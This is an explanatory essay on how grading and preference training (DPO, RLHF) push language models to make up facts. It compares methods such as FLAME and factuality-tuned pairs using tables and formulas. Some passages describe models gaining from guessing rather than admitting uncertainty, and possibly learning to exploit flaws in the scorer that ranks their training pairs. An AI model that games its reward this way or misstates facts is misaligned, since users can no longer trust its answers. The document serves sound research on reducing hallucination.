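The first part of the argument compares writing a true statement with recognizing one. Take a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can sort them by calling a statement valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the model's own output, $\text{err}$, has a lower limit:

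$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen cutoff. If the model sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly, about 20% of its own statements will be errors, minus the two corrections. The first correction is tiny for facts such as birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The second should be small after pretraining, because the pretraining loss pushes models toward good calibration.

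Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

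Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as a judge, and its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented facts.

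Right-or-wrong grading is a special case of the illustration, with $g=1$, $d=1$ and $l=0$. The judge catches every error but deducts nothing for it, so making any claim with a chance of being true raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For $t=0.75$, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and guessing raises the expected score only when $p$ is above 0.75. Preference training can also reward guessing, because raters may heavily penalize the errors they find but find too few of them.

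In the FLAME experiments, the largest source of false claims was probably what the models failed to learn in pretraining. Close to half of the claims in the pretrained model's biographies were already unsupported, and ordinary DPO later lowered precision by only 2.4 points.

But this can't explain why two models with the same pretraining differ. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't either, because the judge in the FLAME experiments didn't grade answers that way. In the theory, a biography is also an error if it contains any falsehood, so one with 27 wrong claims is as bad as one with 35. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for such answers. So while pretraining and grading may be enough to explain why models make things up, they don't explain why a model adds eight more false claims per biography after DPO.

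Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO reduce some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The *Nature* version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), lists RLHF among the effective remedies.

This is compatible with the rise in errors on biographies. Raters can often recognize a familiar conspiracy theory, so training discourages the model from stating it. They are much less likely to notice the wrong year for a minor actress's wedding. Preference training could therefore remove errors that raters recognize while adding ones they miss, although none of these experiments measured both kinds in the same model.

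### Comparisons with newer models

Comparisons of newer models suggest that parts of later training other than human preferences can also make errors worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows two families of open models through their published stages of training. Zephyr, based on Mistral 7B, went through SFT and then DPO. Tülu 3, based on Llama 3.1 8B, went through the same two stages and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

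At each stage, the models put more probability on their top choice for the first token of an answer. Measuring only the first token keeps differences in answer length from affecting the result. The paper concludes that confident errors grew under both DPO and training with verifiable rewards. If so, changing the raters wouldn't solve the whole problem. But this measurement alone doesn't show that answers contain more false claims, because a model can become more certain of its first token without making more of them.

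*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares models trained to reason at length with more conventional ones, including DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Some of the reasoning models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and others on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The reasoning models gave more untruthful answers or false judgments across three benchmarks. This fits the argument about right-or-wrong rewards better than the one about raters who like detail, though the paired models may also differ in other parts of their training.

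To test whether preference training makes models add claims, researchers need to count the true and false claims in long answers before and after training. They can't tell from a single score for a whole response, such as the 0-to-10 GPT-4o-mini rating in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), whether an answer became less accurate or made more claims at the same accuracy.

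## Self-generated training pairs compared with pairs from other sources

In a pilot before designing FLAME, Lin and colleagues found that training Llama-2 7B on more accurate text made the model less accurate. They used only biographies, so that accuracy was the sole aim of training.

One experiment used 500 people of varied nationality, profession and fame. Llama-2-Chat 70B wrote biographies of five of them to serve as examples in the prompt. The pretrained 7B model then wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495 people, 4,950 in all. For a second, off-policy set, a search program added ten Wikipedia passages to each request, and the same 7B model again wrote ten biographies per person.

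Two versions of the model went through SFT, one on each set. Two more went through DPO. For one of these, Lin and colleagues scored the model's own biographies with FActScore, compared all 45 possible pairs for each person, and marked the higher-scoring biography as preferred. For the other, they preferred biographies written with passages over those written without. They tested every version on the 183 people from the original FActScore work:

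| Model | Training text | Factual precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with passages in the prompt | None | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | Its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | Biographies written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
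| DPO | Biographies written with passages, preferred over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last model makes 11.2 more wrong claims and 0.8 fewer correct claims per biography than the SFT model trained on retrieval-assisted text. Lin and colleagues think the retrieved passages contain information the model doesn't have, so training on them encourages it to state things it has no information about. The result is also evidence against a hypothesis Ghosal and colleagues mention, that truthful training text leads a model to adopt a more credible persona, because the retrieval-assisted biographies should have helped if that were the main effect.

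### How DPO can teach detail without knowledge

Suppose a biography written with passages gives an exact date of birth, while the model's own version only mentions the decade. DPO raises the probability of the first sentence and lowers that of the second. The probability of each sentence has two parts, the chance that the model writes that kind of sentence at all and the chance that it then fills in those particular details:

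$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(\text{form} \mid x) + \log \pi(\text{details} \mid \text{form}, x)$$

The score $s(y)$ in the DPO loss splits in the same way, so the gap between the two responses is also a sum:

$$s(y_w) - s(y_l) = \Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{details}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{details}}$ are the gaps due to form and details. The loss falls when either one grows. As in Schulman's argument about SFT, the model can increase $\Delta_{\text{details}}$ only by memorizing dates one at a time, while hundreds of pairs together increase $\Delta_{\text{form}}$. When the model later writes about someone new, only the change in form carries over.

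As an invented example, suppose the model gives an exact date 20% of the time and only a decade 80% of the time, and an exact date has a 10% chance of being right. If training swaps the 20% and the 80%, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.56, although the model has learned no dates. For a new person, the chance of a correct exact date rises from 2% to 8%, and the chance of a wrong one rises from 18% to 72%.

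Self-generated pairs work differently because the model writes both biographies from the same knowledge. When it gives an exact date for someone it knows little about, the date is usually wrong, so it tends to appear in the lower-scoring biography. Training then discourages the model from giving exact dates when it would be guessing. Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast between reward models, in which the one trained on Llama's own answers learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

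The pilot's claim counts suggest that the harm didn't come from copying longer biographies. In biographies of the test people, the pretrained model averaged 36.4 claims without passages and 34.5 with them. If the training biographies followed the same pattern, the preferred ones, written with passages, contained slightly fewer claims than the rejected ones. Yet the model trained on those pairs averaged 47.6 claims. It may have learned an encyclopedic style full of names and dates and then kept adding claims, but Lin and colleagues didn't analyze the wording, so this is a guess.

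DPO also has no built-in stopping point once the model resembles the preferred text, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. If $s(y_w)$ is −5 and $s(y_l)$ is −30, the gap is 25 and the loss is only 0.08. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred responses lost probability in this way and that this hurt the trained model. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be in neither set. In the retrieval-assisted pairs, the rejected biographies are what the model would normally write, so training it away from them could make it write text whose accuracy nobody has measured.

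### Other explanations for the pilot's results

The two SFT models differ by only 2.2 points. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error, and the result may depend on which people were in the test. Assuming the gap varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points, its standard error across 183 people would be about 1.1 points. Repeating the training could shift the gap further. The two models also made almost the same number of correct claims. So the SFT comparison is weak evidence that retrieval-assisted text does harm, but fairly good evidence that it doesn't help much.

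The 18-point gap between the DPO models is much too large to be due to which people happened to be in the test set. But the two sets of pairs differ in more than their source. FActScore ranked each self-generated pair, so the preferred biography always had the higher score. Nobody checked the retrieval-assisted pairs individually. Biographies written with passages are more accurate on average, but in some pairs the rejected one may have been more accurate. FActScore was also the test metric, which favors the model trained on its rankings.

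A better comparison would rank retrieval-assisted biographies against each other. Both responses in a pair would contain outside facts and have a similar style, but one would be more accurate. If DPO on these pairs worked well, the contrast between the two kinds of text would have caused the pilot's problem. If it also made the model less accurate, the outside facts would be a more likely cause. Lin and colleagues didn't run this test, nor did they shuffle the sources while keeping the FActScore ranking.

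The two DPO runs may also have started from different models. Lin and colleagues compare each DPO model with the SFT model trained on the corresponding text, which suggests that the retrieval-assisted run started from the SFT model that scored 35.7%. If so, that model had already been trained to write the preferred kind of biography. Rafailov and colleagues recommend such training when a developer has to use someone else's pairs, but it didn't prevent the damage in this case.

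The pilot covers one task and one 7-billion-parameter model. At 70B, Lin and colleagues found that SFT on self-generated answers led to more accurate biographies than SFT on human-written answers, which is consistent with the pilot's result. They didn't repeat the DPO comparison with retrieval-assisted text at that size.

### Factuality pairs built from the model's own answers

The successful DPO run in the pilot follows a method from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten short biographies for each of 288 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they sampled six answers to each of six questions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are. They then formed every pair of answers to the same prompt and in each pair preferred the one with the higher factuality score.

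They tried two kinds of score, FActScore and one that needed no reference text. For the second, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the pretrained model answered it 20 times. If a share $p_i$ of the answers fell into group $i$, the claim's expected confidence was

$$\text{EC} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

A model that answers 1955 in 70% of samples and 1953 in the other 30% gets a score of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If its probabilities match how often its answers are right, this is also the chance that a sampled answer is correct. The response's score is the average of its claims' scores.

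These are the results for Llama-1 7B on people and conditions held out from training. The claim counts give correct claims first and wrong claims second:

| Training | Biographies: precision | Claims | Medical questions: precision | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 13.5, 6.5 | 60.0% | 10.0, 6.9 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 81.2% | 14.5, 3.7 | 74.6% | 12.6, 4.2 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by expected confidence | 79.0% | 10.8, 3.3 | 64.1% | 11.5, 6.6 |

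With FActScore pairs, the model made fewer errors and stated more correct facts. Training on its own answers must therefore have made some facts it had already learned easier to retrieve, rather than just making it more cautious. Ranking by confidence also raised precision without any outside check on the claims, but the biographies contained 2.7 fewer correct claims on average.

The method used FActScore both to rank the pairs and to measure the results, so the model might have learned to exploit errors in FActScore. To check this, Tian and colleagues hired people to compare 25 responses from each model with the relevant Wikipedia articles. In these checks, precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical answers. The samples are small, but increases this large make it unlikely that most of the gain came from such errors.

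Training on FActScore pairs made responses less fluent, as judged by GPT-4 on 100 samples. GPT-4 preferred them to the SFT model's responses only 33% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on expected-confidence pairs. Training on one topic also helped only a little on the other. Llama-2-Chat's score on biographies rose from 77.4% to 82.1% after training on biographies, but only to 79.6% after training on medical questions.

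Tian and colleagues reported a gain over SFT of 11.6 points on biographies for Llama-1, compared with 3.7 in the FLAME pilot. They used famous people and asked for text long enough to contain about 20 claims, while the pilot included obscure people and averaged about 35 claims. The model probably had more true facts available in their test.

Tian and colleagues had no comparison group trained on off-policy pairs, so their experiment shows that self-generated pairs can work, but not that other pairs are worse. Llama-2 may even have improved by training on another model's text. Its precision on biographies rose from 68.7% to 88.0%, and according to the description of the data, the answers came from Llama-1. If Llama-2 trained on those answers, it gained more from them than Llama-1 did. The two models probably know many of the same facts, which may matter more than which one wrote the answers.

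Even two answers from the same model can differ in length as well as accuracy. For a DPO baseline, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) sampled eight answers per prompt, scored them with VeriScore, and paired the two with the largest factuality gap and a length difference below 10%. The length limit prevents the model from lowering the loss just by writing shorter answers, though the paired answers could still differ in how specific they are.

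### Evidence from image descriptions

Models that describe images also make things up, such as objects that aren't in the picture, and they provide another test of off-policy pairs. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can barely learn from a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write. The exact solution behind DPO only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so even a high reward leaves the probability of such a response close to zero.

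The size of the training steps leads to the same problem. Each step is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s(y_l) - s(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this weight is 0.05 at the start. Suppose training raises the preferred response's probability from $e^{-300}$ to $e^{-200}$, while the rejected response's probability stays the same. Then $s(y_w)$ is 100, and the weight drops to about 0.000005. Training on that pair has practically stopped, but the model still has no realistic chance of writing the preferred response. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), also about images, makes the same argument and calls the effect a vanishing gradient.

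However, an on-policy response can also have a tiny probability. A model could easily produce a 300-token answer in which every token had a 50% chance, yet the probability of that whole answer would be about $e^{-208}$. The average probability per token is more informative. Yang and colleagues measured this average on 200 heavily corrected image descriptions and found that ordinary DPO hardly changed it.

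They then tested a remedy on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. GPT-4V corrected the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible. One version of the model trained by DPO directly, with the corrected descriptions and reference descriptions from an existing dataset preferred over its own. Another version first went through SFT on the same preferred descriptions. The table gives hallucination rates on AMBER, a test with 1,004 images:

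| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| SFT on the preferred descriptions | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO alone | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

SFT made the later DPO stage much more effective. The paper's title calls on-policy data the key, but the preferred descriptions came from outside the model. Yang and colleagues count a response as on-policy if the reference model is reasonably likely to write it, and SFT made these descriptions likely. So the experiment supports matching the reference model to the pairs, which is different from using only self-generated pairs.

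Unlike in the biography pilot, DPO alone also reduced hallucinations here, and so did SFT on outside text. This is probably because the facts are visible in the image. If GPT-4V changes "a brown dog" to "a black dog", the model can learn to use the color in the picture. But a request for a biography contains no clue to the person's date of birth, so a correction can only help if the model memorizes the date or has already learned it. Off-policy text therefore seems most harmful when it contains facts that aren't in the prompt and that the model hasn't already learned.

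Yang and colleagues also compare published methods for the 7B model. RLAIF-V, which uses self-generated pairs, had a hallucination rate of 16.2%, while four earlier methods with off-policy text ranged from 24.5% to 35.6%. The methods used different amounts of data and different judges, so the source of the pairs is only one possible reason for the gap. The lower rates came with some loss of detail, as the 7B model's descriptions covered 47.9% of the objects in the images after SFT and DPO, down from 51.6%.

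### Comparisons on general text tasks

Several papers from 2025 compare self-generated and off-policy pairs for ordinary text prompts. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) changed only the source of the pairs used for DPO. It reports that self-generated pairs help mostly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as math, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Writing a biography has features of both, since each claim is right or wrong but the writer chooses which claims to include.

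*InCo-DPO* (2025) finds that off-policy pairs can make training unstable because they differ from what the model writes, while the quality of self-generated pairs is limited by the model's ability. A method that combines the two performed better than either alone. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the more useful source changes during training.

These results count against a general rule that a model should learn only from its own answers. But they concern overall preference and task performance, and a model can improve on both while making more false claims. Only the FLAME pilot, among the text experiments here, counts false claims to compare the two sources of pairs.

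### What a model's own answers can't provide

Self-generated pairs can make a model state more of the facts it has already learned, but they can't teach it new ones. In the FLAME pilot, the best DPO model reached 41.6%, while the pretrained model reached 55.4% with passages in its prompt. Wikipedia also influenced the DPO model, but only through the FActScore ratings used to rank the biographies, and a ranking doesn't supply the correct date when a biography gets one wrong.

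For short questions, a pair is only useful if the samples include both a right and a wrong answer. If each of $n$ independent samples is right with probability $p$, the chance of getting both is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, four samples give a useful pair 34% of the time, and ten samples do so 65% of the time. If the chance is 1%, ten samples give a useful pair less than 10% of the time. If the model never answers correctly, more samples won't produce a useful pair unless some decline to answer and the scoring ranks those above wrong answers.

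Long answers almost always differ in score and so provide a pair, but it may be a poor one. Suppose one biography has 4 correct claims out of 20 and another has 2 out of 20. The first becomes the preferred response even though it contains 16 false claims, and training can make some of those more likely. Mistakes that appear in both biographies are hard to remove, because a claim that raises or lowers the probability of both responses equally has no effect on the gap between them. Yang and colleagues point out this weakness in self-generated image descriptions and say it makes the method need a lot of data. It could also be why the FLAME biography of Marianne McAndrew still contains the false date of death, if most of the model's samples contained it.

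A developer who wants the model to learn new facts therefore needs outside text and a way to limit the side effects. Kaplan and colleagues compared ways to limit them in SFT on short facts. Accuracy on held-out known facts was 91% with self-distillation and between 78% and 84% with methods that restricted changes to the model's parameters, for a comparable number of new facts learned. The researchers did not test whether self-distillation would also prevent the extra false claims that appeared after DPO on retrieval-assisted biographies.

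## A recipe that mixes factuality pairs with instruction-following pairs

Tian and colleagues found that training only for accuracy can make a model's responses less fluent. A general assistant also gets requests for stories and advice, where counting correct claims isn't very useful. FLAME therefore keeps the usual helpfulness training and adds accuracy training only for fact-seeking prompts.

Lin and colleagues start from the same pretrained Llama-2 70B model and the same 3,200 prompts with human answers as in their conventional baseline. The full procedure has seven steps:

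1. Train an ordinary SFT model on the human answers, and use it to sort the 3,200 prompts into fact-seeking ones and others.
2. Keep the human answers to the 2,187 prompts that aren't fact-seeking. For each of the 1,013 fact-seeking prompts, replace the human answer with ten answers sampled from the pretrained model.
3. Train the pretrained model on this mixed set to get a new SFT model.
4. Have the new SFT model write four responses to each of about 20,000 further prompts and grade each response for helpfulness.
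5. Make an instruction-following pair from the most and least helpful responses to each prompt, unless they tie.
6. If the prompt is fact-seeking, also score the four responses for factual precision. Make a factuality pair from the highest and lowest, but drop it if their helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5.
7. Train the new SFT model by DPO on both sets of pairs together.

### Self-generated answers in SFT

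A pretrained model hasn't learned to answer requests, and may continue a question with more questions. To get usable answers in step 2, Lin and colleagues put five worked examples in the model's prompt. A search program finds the five prompts in the training set that are most similar to the request, and each is shown with its human answer. If the request is for a brief history of coffee, the examples might include an outline of the history of Turkey and a short history of basketball at Duke University.

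The examples give the model a layout and a rough length to follow, but the facts about coffee have to come from pretraining, unless one of the similar prompts covers the same subject, in which case the model could copy the human writer's facts. Nobody filters the ten answers for accuracy, so the model also trains on its own mistakes. This stage is meant to keep out facts that only the human writers knew, and it doesn't correct errors the model already makes.

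Each fact-seeking prompt has ten answers and each of the other prompts has one, so about 82% of the answers are for fact-seeking prompts. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they weight the answers to correct this imbalance.

They compare the new SFT model with two others. The win rates in this table are against the ordinary SFT model, and the other columns give factual precision:

| Answers used in SFT | Win rate | Biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
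|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human for all prompts | 50.0% | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Self-generated for all prompts | 48.1% | 48.5% | 42.0% | 53.3% |
| Self-generated for fact-seeking prompts, human for the rest | 51.2% | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% |

The mixed set raised precision by 4.8 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, and made almost no difference on FAVA. On average, biographies contained 7.3 fewer wrong claims and only 1.2 fewer correct ones.

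Lin and colleagues take the 48.1% win rate as a sign that human answers teach a model to follow instructions better. But that rate is only about one standard error below 50%, so this test can't show whether the human answers helped. Human answers are still a sensible choice for stories or advice, where the writer's extra knowledge does little harm.

### Four responses and two pairs

An invented example shows how the pairing works. Suppose the prompt is "Give me a short history of the accordion", and the model's four responses get these scores:

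| Response | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | Correct claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| B | 4.00 | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| C | 3.33 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| D | 2.33 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Response A is the most helpful and D the least, so in the instruction-following pair A is the preferred response and D the rejected one. B has the highest precision and A the lowest, and their helpfulness scores differ by only 0.33, so in the factuality pair B is preferred and A is rejected.

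A is preferred in one pair and rejected in the other, but the two pairs don't conflict. Together they push the model to rank B first, then A, then D. Ordinary helpfulness training would have used only the first pair, making A more likely even though half of its claims are false.

#### What the helpfulness filter prevents

Now suppose that all five of D's claims are correct. D would have the highest precision, and without the filter the factuality pair would prefer D to A, the exact reverse of the instruction-following pair. If $z = \beta\,(s(A) - s(D))$, the two pairs together contribute a loss of

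$$-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)$$

which is lowest at $z = 0$. The pairs would cancel, and the model would learn nothing about either quality from them. If factuality pairs like this one dominated, the model would learn to give very short, safe answers. The filter drops the pair because A and D differ by 2 points in helpfulness.

A factuality pair can reverse the instruction-following pair for the same prompt only if it contains the most and least helpful responses. Such a pair passes the filter only if all four responses are within 0.5 points of one another.

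The filter also removes pairs in which the more accurate response is much more helpful. Suppose only one of D's five claims is correct, so the factuality pair would reasonably prefer B to D. B is also a fuller answer, so DPO could raise its probability by teaching the model to write fuller answers, as the instruction-following pairs already do. When the two responses are about equally helpful, accuracy is more likely to be the main difference between them.

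The judge's instructions call for whole-point grades, and each helpfulness score is the average of three grades, so scores should move in steps of one third. The limit therefore allows only differences of 0 and 0.33, which means the three grades for one response can add up to at most one point more than those for the other.

### How reliable the factuality scores are

The example treats the precision scores as correct, but in practice they come from two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. One breaks each sentence of a response into separate claims. The other labels each claim true or false based on ten Wikipedia passages.

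The search for passages uses the user's prompt and doesn't look up each claim separately. For a question about actors who started on Broadway, the ten passages may not mention the year of Meryl Streep's debut. The checker then has to judge that claim without evidence, so a correct date could lower the score.

Lin and colleagues tested the scorer on responses in which people had marked the false statements. They ranked the responses by the number of errors the scorer found and compared this ranking with the human one. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

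$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scorer reached 0.34. If there were no ties, it would put about 67% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% by chance.

This was the best of the six versions they tried. Reducing the number of passages to five lowered the figure to 0.32, and checking whole sentences instead of separate claims lowered it to 0.25. Using the 70B SFT model as the checker gave 0.31, so a much larger model didn't help.

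The test doesn't quite match how FLAME uses the scorer, because the test counts errors while FLAME ranks responses by their share of correct claims. FLAME also uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses, which should be easier to tell apart than two chosen at random. But all four answer the same prompt, so they may share many claims.

Training can tolerate a good deal of random error in the ranking. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of similar pairs have the wrong response marked as preferred, and let $z$ be $\beta$ times the gap between the more and less accurate response. The average loss is then

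$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-z)$$

and it is lowest when $\sigma(z) = 1-\epsilon$. If a third of the labels are wrong, this happens at $z \approx 0.7$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap itself is about 7, so the more accurate kind of response has become roughly 1,000 times as likely relative to the other as it was before training. The model can therefore still learn a strong preference for accuracy.

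Systematic errors are more worrying. If the scorer regularly rejects true claims that are missing from its ten passages, training will discourage the model from making them. FActScore, which measures the final results, also uses a Llama model to check claims against Wikipedia, so it may share some of the scorer's mistakes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much their model exploits such weaknesses. They checked only a few example answers by hand, whereas Tian and colleagues had people count errors in a larger sample.

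### The training mixture

The responses of the new SFT model yield 18,603 instruction-following pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs. DPO runs for 500 steps with 64 pairs in each, or 32,000 in all, with $\beta = 0.1$. It takes about four hours on 64 A100 processors. The mixture can be written as a weighted sum of two ordinary DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{help}}) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{fact}})$$

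Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{help}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{fact}}$ are the two sets of pairs, and $w$ is the share of training pairs that come from the first. This share determines how strongly the model trains for each goal, but Lin and colleagues don't state it clearly. They write that they "uniformly sample between" the two sets, which could mean either of two things:

| Reading | Share of factuality pairs, $1-w$ | Times each factuality pair appears | Times each instruction-following pair appears |
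|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the draws come from each set | 50% | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Every pair is equally likely | 18% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The first reading is closer to the wording, but readers can't check it against the code because Lin and colleagues never released it, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Anyone who rebuilds FLAME therefore has to guess how much weight to give accuracy.

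All the DPO models train for the same number of steps, so the conventional baseline trains on each of its instruction-following pairs about 1.7 times. FLAME samples evenly from factuality and instruction-following pairs, so it trains on the latter only about half as often. Ordinary DPO made biographies less accurate, so some of FLAME's advantage on biographies could come from training less on instruction-following pairs.

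### Results with one kind of pair and with both

The next table compares five models after DPO. Win rates are now against the conventional baseline in the first row. "Mixed" means self-generated answers for fact-seeking prompts and human answers for the rest. Claim counts are averages per biography, with correct claims before wrong ones.

| SFT answers | Pairs used in DPO | Win rate | Biography | Claims | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
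|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Instruction-following only | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6, 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Human | Factuality only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8, 23.9 | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7, 30.3 | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Mixed | Instruction-following only | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0, 28.7 | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Mixed | Both (FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9, 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |

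Training on factuality pairs alone made the model more accurate than the baseline on all three sets, but the model lost about 59% of the helpfulness comparisons, which is about five standard errors from an even result. Its biographies had 11.1 fewer wrong claims and 4.8 fewer correct ones.

This model was still more helpful than the SFT model it started from, which won only 27.1% of comparisons with the baseline. That is a little surprising, since the filter keeps only pairs with similar helpfulness scores. Removing the SFT model's obvious faults may have been enough to make it more helpful. For example, the SFT model's list of Broadway actors repeats the same few names until it reaches the length limit.

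Adding the instruction-following pairs brought the win rate back to about 50%. The model kept roughly half of the accuracy gain on biographies and Alpaca Fact, and 70% of it on FAVA. When training also started from the new SFT model, the resulting model, FLAME, was slightly more accurate than the one trained on factuality pairs alone, without that model's loss in helpfulness.

FLAME makes 6.5 fewer wrong claims per answer than the baseline on biographies, 9.1 fewer on Alpaca Fact and 4.6 fewer on FAVA. It also states about one more correct fact per answer on each set, so its higher precision doesn't come from leaving out correct facts.

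#### Which change matters more

Most of the gain on biographies comes from changing the SFT answers, which alone raises precision from 42.3% to 46.3%. Adding factuality pairs then raises it to 47.9%. The factuality pairs contribute more on the more varied prompts, adding 4.8 of the 7.1 points gained on Alpaca Fact and 3.9 of the 6.0 points gained on FAVA.

The biography results are also the hardest to attribute to the factuality pairs. With human SFT answers and both kinds of pair, precision is 44.9%, almost the same as the 44.7% before DPO. A shorter run on instruction-following pairs alone might have given similar precision, though perhaps with a lower win rate. Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

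Reduced exposure doesn't explain the results on the other two sets as easily. On Alpaca Fact, ordinary DPO raised precision to 41.6%, and the mixture raised it to 45.0%. On FAVA, the mixture reached 56.4%, higher than the model scored before DPO or after training on instruction-following pairs alone. The factuality pairs probably helped there.

FLAME's DPO stage still makes biographies less accurate. Each biography gains 6.0 correct claims and 9.0 wrong ones, and precision falls from 49.5% after SFT to 47.9%, about 5 points below the pretrained model with sample biographies in its prompt. But on broad questions, the model learned to give more detail without making more mistakes. The DPO stage adds 5.8 correct claims and removes 2.2 wrong ones on Alpaca Fact. On FAVA, it adds 9.7 correct claims and leaves the number of wrong ones almost unchanged.

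#### Length and helpfulness

Shorter answers explain only a small part of the gain. Among the models with human SFT answers, adding factuality pairs made biographies 7% shorter than the baseline's but reduced wrong claims by 13%. On Alpaca Fact, answers were 4% shorter and had 17% fewer wrong claims. Average length over all AlpacaEval prompts hardly changed, as expected if the factuality pairs mainly affect fact-seeking prompts.

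In the slides for their conference talk, Lin and colleagues claim that FLAME automatically adjusts the length of its responses to the difficulty of the question. Their examples don't support this very well. FLAME's biography of Ji Sung, a well-known South Korean actor, is about 190 words long, hardly longer than the 180 words it wrote about the obscure Marianne McAndrew. The Ji Sung biography also gives his date of birth as 29 February 1977, although 1977 wasn't a leap year. The baseline makes the same mistake, while the ordinary SFT model gives 27 February.

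FLAME's 51.2% win rate over the baseline is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 55%, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it doesn't show that FLAME is more helpful. The result is evidence against a large loss of helpfulness, but Amatya and colleagues got a win rate of only 37.7% when they rebuilt the method.

The judge may have missed many of the factual errors. On Alpaca Fact, which makes up 30% of the AlpacaEval prompts, FLAME makes about nine fewer wrong claims per answer. A judge that noticed most of those errors would probably have given FLAME a higher win rate.

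FLAME had little effect on other benchmarks. It scored 69.1% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 69.3% for the baseline, and 58.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 59.3%. The two models scored the same on the version of TruthfulQA in which a model picks one correct option. Lin and colleagues suggest that FLAME brings no gain on such tests because it mainly trains the model to write long answers.

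### Other ways of choosing the factuality pairs

Using only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses wastes some information. In the accordion example, if all of D's claims are correct, the filter drops the pair of D and A. The prompt then contributes no factuality pair, even though B is more accurate than A and about as helpful.

Lin and colleagues therefore tried a variant that considers all six pairs for each prompt. It keeps a pair if the precision scores differ by at least 20 points and the helpfulness scores by at most 0.5. This rule would recover the preference for B over A. It also removes the pairs with nearly equal precision that the standard method allows. In a response with 35 claims, a single wrong label changes the score by almost 3 points, so a small gap means little.

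Another variant combines the two scores into one:

$$r(y) = h(y) + 5f(y)$$

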